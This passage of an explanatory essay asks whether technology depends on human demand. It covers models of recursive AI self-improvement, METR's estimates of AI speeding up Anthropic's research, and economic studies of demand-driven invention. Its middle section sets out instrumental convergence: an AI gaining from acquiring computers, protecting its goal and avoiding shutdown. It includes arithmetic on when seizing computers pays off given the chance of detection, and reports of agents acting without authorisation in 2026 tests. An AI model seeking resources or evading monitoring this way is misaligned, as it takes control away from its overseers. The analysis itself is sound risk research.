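A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort, and the exponent λ measures how much extra effort increases progress. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort produces about 52 per cent more progress. The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one.

If a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. Now suppose AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives a growth rate of

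A^(λ − β)

This rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

| Doubling of A | Months needed if β = 0.5 | Months needed if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 6th | 8.5 | 24 |
| 11th | 6 | 48 |

Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger, take seven and a half years when β is 0.5 and twenty years when it is 0.8. Machines do all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a claim that Cunningham and colleagues single out as a mistake. The faster case would be hard to recognise at first, since the second doubling takes only about three weeks less than the first. In that case, the formula makes A infinite after about 15 years, which is impossible in a real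 system, so something outside the formula would have to limit A before then.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue through a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. It also points out that progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work done grows fast enough to compensate.

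The assumption that effort rises in proportion to A is a strong one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates only if each doubling of A raises total research effort by more than 78 per cent. Effort would rise by less than that if research still needed human judgement that AI lacked, if experiments used up all the available computers, or if data ran short.

AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model costs £100, split equally between a step that AI can improve and one it cannot. If AI cuts the first step's cost to a tenth, the total falls to £55. Cutting it to a hundredth saves only another £4.50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging apples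 in an orchard, which helps a lot until only the high ones are left.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

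The measured gain is probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The true gain is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' work is only part of research.

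However, the 15 per cent threshold is shaky. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as research effort does. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. They describe their calibration as very rough and expect the gain per point to rise. The finding therefore suggests that AI has probably not crossed the threshold yet, but it is not a reason to dismiss the loop.

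Anthropic publishes a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In August 2026, 26 per cent of the measured work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no area had reached AL5.

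How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if people have to spend time checking its output. By June 2026, human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

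Anthropic also has a threshold for speed. It plans to strengthen security and monitoring before AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic denied that its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

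The newest assessment, published in November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts Anthropic much closer to the threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

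METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but warned that this number was uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, so the gain came mainly from people working with AI.

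The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and he promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stood.

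According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report from February, citing problems that included the survey's small sample and its framing (METR, 2026).

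A twofold acceleration doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In the equation above, with λ = 0.6, progress doubles if research effort rises about 3.2 times, whatever β is. A company that adopts useful AI tools could therefore see one large jump, then a slowdown as the remaining problems get harder. To distinguish a self-sustaining loop from a single jump, observers would need to see the pace keep rising while staff and chips stayed constant, but AI companies have been adding both. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

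AI working alone has had more modest results in tests. In an online contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each one per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then tested six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, on improving an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 would have paid for a speed-up of about 4 per cent.

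### Who pays for the loop

A loop that is "self-sustaining" in Cunningham and colleagues' sense can keep accelerating without additional people or chips, but it still needs the ones it has. Somebody must pay for electricity, replace broken chips and keep the data centre cool. If chips lasted five years and nobody bought new ones, even a brilliant research system would then have little left to run on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that highly autonomous self-improvement may still depend on human infrastructure or resources.

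Research also uses far more computing power than training the finished models does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. Using AI as a researcher adds to the cost. In an OpenAI chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

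AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors provide most of the money they spend. Investors can fund a company with few customers for years, usually because they expect more customers later. The demand for research chips then derives from expected sales. A government that wants a military advantage may pay for them without expecting any sales.

Sales could also make the difference between a loop that fades and one that accelerates. In a fuller version of the model, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI. Progress accelerates if

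strength of the research loop + strength of the loops through revenue > 1

If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loops add 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Without customers, the total falls to 0.6 and progress fades, so the acceleration depends on demand. If the research loop alone had a strength of 1.1, progress would accelerate on the existing chips, and losing customers would slow it only if the owners became unable or unwilling to keep the chips running.

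Cunningham and colleagues think AI may at first improve fastest at narrow tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code and optimising algorithms, and more slowly at the messier work that most of the economy needs. That would strengthen the demand argument, because investors would have little reason to keep buying chips for a system that got very good at improving its own test scores but no better at anything customers wanted.

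Better methods may also be useless without more computers. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that a model's ability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A further achieves nothing until somebody buys more chips. Real progress is probably less constrained than this, although there is evidence that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. The public can affect the supply of chips as well as customers can: local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

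The self-improvement loop therefore does not by itself refute the claim that technology would stop without human demand. It could weaken that claim by speeding up the design of robots, mines and power stations that run without people. If machines made everything they needed, the result would be the machine-only economy, and the owners' motive for allowing it would matter again. But a power station takes time to build however quickly a machine designs it, and meanwhile the loop needs people willing to supply it.

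### Obtaining resources without a customer

An AI system might not wait for people to supply it with resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one pursued as a means to another goal.

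Suppose developers give an AI the single goal of proving as many theorems as possible. It can prove more with more computers, but will prove fewer if somebody changes its goal to writing poetry and none if somebody switches it off. If it can plan well enough to see this, it has a reason to acquire computers, protect its goal and avoid being switched off. The same reasoning applies if the goal is making steel or predicting the weather. The AI would have this reason even if nobody wanted it to acquire anything and it wasn't hostile to anyone.

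Such a system's demand for chips would be derived demand, but it would derive from the system's goal instead of a human want. McAllester's planner who valued only spare robots had the same structure, except that someone had chosen that goal on purpose. The instrumental-goals argument therefore directly challenges the claim that technology depends on human demand, because it gives a reason, independent of any owner's motive, why production might continue.

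One objection is that the argument assumes a goal without limits. An AI whose task is to book a train ticket for under £50 gains almost nothing from a second data centre. Defenders answer that extra resources may make even a limited task a little more likely to succeed, and that companies also want systems for long, open-ended projects.

Resources can be useful to a system without being worth the risk of taking them. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of completing its task, and could raise this to 90 per cent by taking over some extra computers. If people have a 20 per cent chance of catching it and switching it off first, taking the computers lowers its overall chance of success to 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent. If the chance of being caught is only 5 per cent, taking them raises its chance of success to 85.5 per cent. The system gains by taking them only if the chance of detection is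 below about 11 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore remove the incentive, but it returns if systems' ability to hide outpaces people's ability to detect them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the argument's logic in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. Developers also do not choose an AI's goals at random. They train it to be helpful and to accept correction, which should make dangerous goals less likely if the training works. People who worry about AI reply that training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons that stop applying once nobody can correct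 it.

AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests and training in 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. This evidence from real systems makes it harder to call the idea pure speculation. But METR described such a deployment as "minimal", and operating unnoticed on a company's computers requires far less than running an economy.

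A system that took over other people's computers would still depend on human demand for some time. The owners would be paying for the electricity because they wanted the computers for something else, and if they went bankrupt, the system would lose its power supply. If it sold services, it would depend on its customers. To be independent, it would have to control the production of power and chips, or control the people who produce them. Controlling the people is probably quicker. Production would then still need human work but would no longer respond to what people wanted.

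### How forecasters explain their odds

The Forecasting Research Institute held a large forecasting tournament on risks to humanity in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. The medians were about 12 and 2 per cent for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasters who gave low odds stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and expected governments to respond to warnings. Those who gave high odds expected people to build very capable systems and fail to control their goals. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

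In 2024 the institute published a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 22 people discussed the subject for weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Discussion barely narrowed the gap, although each side came to understand the other's reasons. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to change slowly, and thought that predicting an unprecedented disaster required strong evidence. The worried participants thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on the other side. Both groups saw a substantial chance of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. One of the questions that mattered most to them was whether evaluators would soon find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid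 being shut down.

More recent forecasts concern AI improving itself rather than catastrophe. In a METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. METR's November finding surprised several specialists, including members of its own team. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. A doubling on Anthropic's index is not the tripling that forecasters were asked about in 2025, but it suggests that cautious forecasts of how fast AI would improve itself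 were too low.

Cautious forecasts of catastrophe were not necessarily too low by the same amount. Suppose two people both give a 60 per cent chance that AI will come to improve itself autonomously. One thinks such a system has a two-thirds chance of seeking power that nobody wants it to have, and a one-half chance of succeeding if it does, which gives 20 per cent overall. The other puts those chances at 2 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives 0.12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the whole gap between the two groups in the 2024 study even though the two people agree about self-improvement. Part of the remaining dispute is about how long the people who supply the chips and electricity could still withhold them, and whether they would notice in time that they should.

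## Statistical studies of demand and invention

Economists have spent about seventy years measuring how research done by people responds to demand from buyers, using data that go back to the nineteenth century. Their studies mainly test the first premise of the demand argument, that people develop technology because somebody wants what it does.

### Corn seed and railway patents

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of maize, yields more than ordinary corn. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s, but some regions started much later than others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state and crop district:

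P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling that the share reaches, b is the speed of the change, and a sets when the change starts. With b = 1, the share takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 per cent of its ceiling, and with b = 0.5 it takes eight.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches dated the start of hybrid corn in each area from the year it reached 10 per cent of the corn land. That was 1936 in parts of Iowa, but after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. These dates are the part of the study closest to invention, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn. The rank correlation between the density of corn and early entry was 0.7 (1 would be an exact match), and 0.9 without the Southeast. Profit also helped to explain how fast farmers switched. Hybrids yielded 15 to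 20 per cent more almost everywhere, so they added 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that had given 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that had given 20.

Griliches admitted that he could hardly separate the effects of poor corn from those of poor people, since the two usually occurred together. Supply mattered as well. Public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more work on hybrids than their states' corn acreage would suggest, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. The breeding method itself dates from 1918 at the latest and came from Connecticut, well outside the Corn Belt. The study therefore shows that demand influenced where people adapted and used an existing method, but not that it produced the method.

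Jacob Schmookler studied invention more directly by counting patents. He was arguing against sociologists who thought that each invention grew almost inevitably out of earlier knowledge and cited cases of simultaneous invention as evidence. He replied that their view could not explain why an invention appears when it does, or why people develop only some of the inventions that existing knowledge allows. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) reported early results for American railways, where patents had risen and fallen with investment and share prices for about a century.

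| Turning point | Share prices | Investment | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Low | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| Highest peak | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Low | 1920 | 1917–20 | 1921 |
| Peak | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Low | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

The Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, so invention and investment turned at roughly the same time. Schmookler checked whether important inventions might have set off the waves of investment, using a list of about 250 inventions and resolving every doubtful date in favour of that idea. Even so, the inventions led investment at only three of seven low points and three of seven peaks.

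His main explanation was that an improvement to a product earns more when the product is selling well. He also noted that many companies set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales, so their research spending almost always rises with sales. At those companies, customers fund research without necessarily influencing what the researchers work on.

Schmookler acknowledged limits to his result. The inventions that create an industry have to come before any investment in it, and for railways almost all of them came from abroad. He added that science might have looked more important if his list of farm inventions had included hybrid corn. The long decline in railway investment and invention after about 1910 also complicates his result. Investors and inventors left the railways because cars and trucks were taking railway traffic, so an invention in one industry had reduced the demand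 for inventions in another.

### More industries and weaker correlations

Schmookler's best-known evidence, from his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*, is a comparison of up to 23 industries that bought machinery, in various periods between 1936 and 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in the number of patents on machinery for those industries. An industry that invested twice as much as another attracted about twice as many patents.

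Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, pointed out that this sample contained only 6 to 8 per cent of American patents and too many old industries, such as lumber and clothing. He repeated the test with 443 large corporations and 245 manufacturing industries. Four students read all 15,112 patents that the firms had received over about ten months and recorded which industries would use each invention. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in machinery patents, or 38 per cent in the logarithmic form that Schmookler preferred. In that form, doubling investment was associated with about 61 per cent more patents. For new materials, spending accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. He also checked whether fast-rising wages led to the invention of more labour-saving machinery, and found no sign that they did.

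Scherer then sorted the patents by the industry that had produced them. Sales alone accounted for 24 per cent of the variation. When he allowed for differences in technological opportunity, meaning how much useful knowledge an industry had to draw on, the figure rose to 81 per cent. An extra billion dollars of sales went with about 12 more patents in mechanical industries but about 95 in electronics. This was because engineers could find more to invent in electronics (and perhaps because companies there patented more of what they found), not because electronics customers wanted improvements eight times as badly. Scherer sorted the industries before he ran the analysis, so he did not pick the groups to suit the result, but he still relied on his own judgement of how rich each industry's knowledge was.

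### Need and demand

By the late 1970s, studies of individual companies had made demand pull a popular theory. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed those studies and rejected most of their conclusions. One objection was that researchers had defined demand so broadly that it included any need. To an economist, demand is the quantity people will buy at each price, and it rises when they will buy more at the same price. Needs cannot be measured this way, and they are unlimited, so in hindsight one can find a need behind any successful product.

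People needed a cure for infections just as badly in 1828 as in 1928, so the need cannot explain why Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Need also cannot explain why nobody has cured the common cold. Researchers who treat needs as demand will find demand behind every invention they examine, so no result could contradict the claim that demand drives invention.

The claim that all technology depends on demand often relies on the same ambiguity. It may mean only that somebody had a use for every technology that lasted, which is nearly a truism and is also true of a weapon that both sides in an arms race wish nobody had built. The claim that invention follows what people are willing to pay for is more definite, but Scherer's figures show that it is only partly true.

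Mowery and Rosenberg also complained that many of the studies left out basic research, confused the spread of an invention with the invention itself, and selected cases by their outcome. Every successful product has buyers, so a sample of successes can't show whether people also invent things that nobody has asked for. They accepted that demand is necessary but not sufficient. Commercial success requires demand almost by definition, but it's much less obvious that invention does.

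Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, argued that a really new product comes before its market, so the inventor has no demand curve to respond to, only a vaguer need. If they are right, researchers who insist on measurable demand can test demand pull properly only for improvements to things that people already buy. Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies and judged the evidence on push and pull inconclusive overall.

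### Changes in demand that inventors did not cause

Because successful inventions also create markets, economists look for changes in demand that inventors could not have brought about.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the ages of Americans to estimate how market size affects the development of new drugs. Different age groups take different drugs, so when a large generation reaches middle age, the market for heart medicines grows whether or not anyone has invented a better one. They estimated that a 1 per cent larger potential market leads to about 5 per cent more new non-generic drugs. The effect largely survived when they allowed for earlier trends and for changes in the technology of drug research.

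The estimate is hard to believe, because taken literally it implies that a market 10 per cent larger would lead to about 60 per cent more drugs. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, also found a positive effect in the world market, but estimated that a market 10 per cent larger would lead to only 2.5 per cent more treatments. The study used deaths from each group of diseases, together with countries' national incomes, to isolate changes in demand that new drugs had not caused. It counted only new chemical entities, which excludes new versions of old drugs, but this cannot explain the whole gap, since Acemoglu and Linn also found a large effect on new molecular entities.

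Energy prices provide another test, because few inventors can influence the price of oil. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 fields, including solar energy, fuel cells and heat pumps. He also estimated the usefulness of each field's existing knowledge from how often later patents cited earlier ones. Higher prices and better existing knowledge both led to more patents. Because Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, his result concerns the direction of invention. Inventors may have moved to energy from other fields without inventing more in total.

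In 1999, Newell and colleagues found a similar pattern among air conditioners listed in Sears catalogues. According to *Environmental Policy in the Presence*, energy prices affected the direction of innovation for many products but not its overall rate. *Fueling the innovative process* notes that as energy prices rose, manufacturers offered more of the efficient models that were already feasible, so part of the change may not have been invention.

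Economists have continued to find that demand changes the direction of research. Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, searched the text of American patent applications published from 2010 to 2026 for technologies that help people work from home. The share of applications for these technologies rose by about two-thirds within three years of the start of the pandemic, and was still about 50 per cent above its earlier level after five years. Most of the lasting increase was in telecommunications, such as video conferencing and speech recognition. These fields existed long before 2020, so inventors could respond quickly. The pandemic changed much besides where people worked, however, and a share of patents doesn't show how useful the inventions were.

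Some firms are better placed to respond than others. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, followed French manufacturers whose foreign markets grew for reasons unrelated to the firms. These manufacturers took out more patents, but the entire increase came from those that were already more productive. *Input Trade Shocks and the Direction of Innovation* (2026) examines changes in input prices instead. Its main finding is that these changes affect the direction of innovation more than its amount. Firms at the technological frontier were the most likely to move into related fields, while smaller and less productive firms mostly changed how much they innovated.

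### When the state is the customer

Governments can raise demand for an invention by promising to buy it, or they can pay for the research directly. During the Second World War, the American government paid for research on an enormous scale through its Office of Scientific Research and Development. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced all the inventions the office funded. They found that the funding helped clusters of technology firms grow around the country, with more new high-tech companies and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The funding also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies the office had supported.

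The office closed after the war, but invention in these fields continued without the demand that had funded it. Gross and Sampat think it persisted mainly because firms and inventors gain from being near others in the same field. But the armed forces and the public went on buying electronics, so inventors still had customers. The office may also have chosen places and fields that would have grown anyway. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalising too far from the war.

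Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are an example of the other approach. The American armed forces wanted missile controls smaller and more reliable than the available parts allowed. According to the National Academies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first integrated circuits in response to this demand, without direct government funding. Early customers wanted the circuits for missile guidance, and nearly all of today's computing descends from those circuits.

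A guaranteed market does not always encourage invention. California's policies to support wind power created a market worth billions of dollars. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) used the wind patents that later patents cited most often as a rough guide to important inventions. Applications for these patents fell steeply just as the market began to grow rapidly.

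This may be because manufacturers with a design that sells can earn more by building it cheaply than by replacing it, and because an inventor whose idea would take ten years to pay off has to believe that the subsidies will last that long. Citations are an imperfect measure, and the study covers one technology in one period, so Nemet's result doesn't overturn the studies of drugs and energy prices. But it suggests that strong demand may lead people to build and improve more machines without producing the novel designs that Premise 1 of the demand argument also requires.

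### Zero demand, and who the buyers are

Together, these studies are strong evidence that spending influences what people invent, within the limits of what they know how to do. The evidence that it influences how much they invent is less consistent. The demand argument also requires that invention stop, or at least lose its direction, when human demand disappears, and no study has data from an industry with no demand.

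Scherer's figures illustrate the difficulty. He fitted two equations to the relationship between an industry's sales in millions of dollars, S, and its patents, P:

P = 40.2 + 0.0135S

P = k × S^0.904

In the second equation, k is a constant. Both equations fit the data moderately well, but if sales fall to zero, the first predicts about 40 patents and the second predicts none. This difference comes entirely from the form of the equations, so we can't learn from either prediction what would happen in a world without buyers. Nor can we learn this from an estimate that a market 10 per cent larger brings 2.5 per cent more drugs, because it describes modest changes in existing markets.

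Inventors may also have motives that do not come from the market. Mehic (2026), in *Inventing Green*, found that people who lived in areas with more radioactive fallout as children were more likely to become inventors of green technology. This suggests that early experience can affect what people choose to invent, though their employers may still have hired them because green products were selling.

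The buyers in these studies are mostly businesses rather than the public. Schmookler studied purchases by railway companies and Scherer studied purchases by manufacturers, so both largely measured derived demand. Griliches's farmers bought seed to grow corn for sale. Even for medicines, Dubois and colleagues define the market to include what insurers and governments will spend on patients' behalf. Such demand usually depends on something that people want, but the patent counts don't show whether it does. In a machine-only economy, patents could follow investment as closely as they did in the railway industry, even though no person would be buying anything.

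## Independent inventions and isolated societies as tests of inevitability

Schmookler opposed the view that inventions follow almost inevitably from earlier knowledge, but it still has defenders. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make a forceful case for it in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined which technologies people will develop, and roughly in what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

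Economic incentives depend largely on what people will pay for. Like Heilbroner's determinism, this view is therefore compatible with the dependence claim but conflicts with the control claim.

### Four claims in one essay

The essay claims that people discover the "tech tree", the network in which each invention depends on earlier ones, rather than design it, and that they do not control which technologies they end up with. It also claims that AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable and that full automation is desirable.

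None of these claims implies the next. Inventions could follow a fixed order even if people stop partway through it. Even if people can't resist any powerful technology, AI that assists workers might be more powerful than AI that replaces them. And an outcome could be both inevitable and bad.

Barnett and colleagues support the claim about full automation with the example of cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good reason to expect demand for such robots, provided they become cheap and reliable enough and customers don't care who does the work.

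The case for desirability is much shorter and consists mainly of hoped-for benefits, such as medical cures and an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply, complains that this case offers no evidence. Its author is a self-described technological determinist who worries about AI for that reason, and who shares Kulveit and colleagues' concern about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, argues against Mechanize by quoting one of its founders, Barnett, who had earlier put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity.

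Both sides have something to gain. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago's company is building the kind of AI he recommends instead. He thinks the job advertisement undermines the argument, because nobody needs to recruit for something inevitable. But Barnett and colleagues say only that people can't prevent full automation, and they explicitly allow that people can speed it up.

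### What duplicate inventions can show

The main evidence for a fixed order is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still supplies the world's aluminium, which passes a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

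The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent invention in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922). They took the list as a sign that inventions depend more on what a culture already knows than on any particular genius. The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in 1961, arguing that independent duplication is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his reasons was that researchers often abandon a project when somebody else publishes first, so several others may have been close to making a discovery that is credited to one person.

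The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, which gave him 1,546 cases. As the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) describes the result, the inventors looked almost interchangeable. But the pattern Simonton found is also what chance would produce. If people make each possible invention μ times on average, and chance decides who finds what, the share of possible inventions that people make exactly k times is

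P(k) = μ^k × e^−μ / k!

Suppose a thousand researchers each make one invention, picked at random from a thousand possible ones, so that μ, the average number of inventors per possible invention, is 1. About 368 of the possible inventions will have no inventor, another 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. Of the 632 that exist, 42 per cent will have more than one inventor. A historian of this world would find many duplicates and might well conclude that inventions are inevitable, even though 37 per cent of the possible ones were never made.

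| Average number of inventors per possible invention | Existing inventions with several inventors | Possible inventions that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.7% |

Only an average μ like the one in the bottom row would justify calling inventions inevitable, and the records suggest a lower one. In this model, the ratio of inventions with three inventors to those with two is μ/3. Merton counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three, which implies a μ of about 0.85. If μ were 5, there would be more discoveries with three discoverers than with two.

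That estimate is probably too low, because publication stops rivals from finishing and historians may overlook a third inventor. The model also gives every invention the same chance, whereas some may be nearly certain and others very unlikely. Aluminium smelting could have been close to certain by 1886, and a list of duplicates will be full of such cases. The model therefore shows that plenty of duplicates would turn up even if many possible technologies were missing, but not that 37 per cent of them are. No list of existing inventions is enough to work out how many are missing.

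Hall and Héroult were also less independent than they seem. They had learned the same chemistry, and generators had recently made large electric currents affordable in both their countries. Their story is good evidence that the world would have had cheap aluminium without either man, but poor evidence about a civilisation with different science and wants. It also doesn't show whether people could have kept aluminium out of use by a joint decision, as the two fishing villages could with trawlers.

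### How much the prerequisites decide

Barnett and colleagues also argue from the fact that inventions have prerequisites. For example, nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. In Asterisk's *The universal tech tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his chart of more than 1,550 technologies and likewise finds that inventions always build on earlier ones.

But prerequisites rule out some orders and leave others open. If there are four inventions, and B requires A and D requires C, six of the 24 possible orders satisfy both requirements. People could develop A and B first, or C and D first, or alternate between the two pairs. Drago makes this point about computer security. Defensive software needs computers and networks, but people can work on better defences without waiting for better attacks.

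Prerequisites also do not determine how soon an invention follows. Spectacle-makers had been grinding lenses for about three centuries when the telescope appeared in 1608, though the early lenses may have been too poor for a telescope. Barnett and colleagues give a faster example. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. However, almost any invention will look prompt if one starts counting when the last prerequisite arrives, because the count leaves out how long people took to produce the prerequisites.

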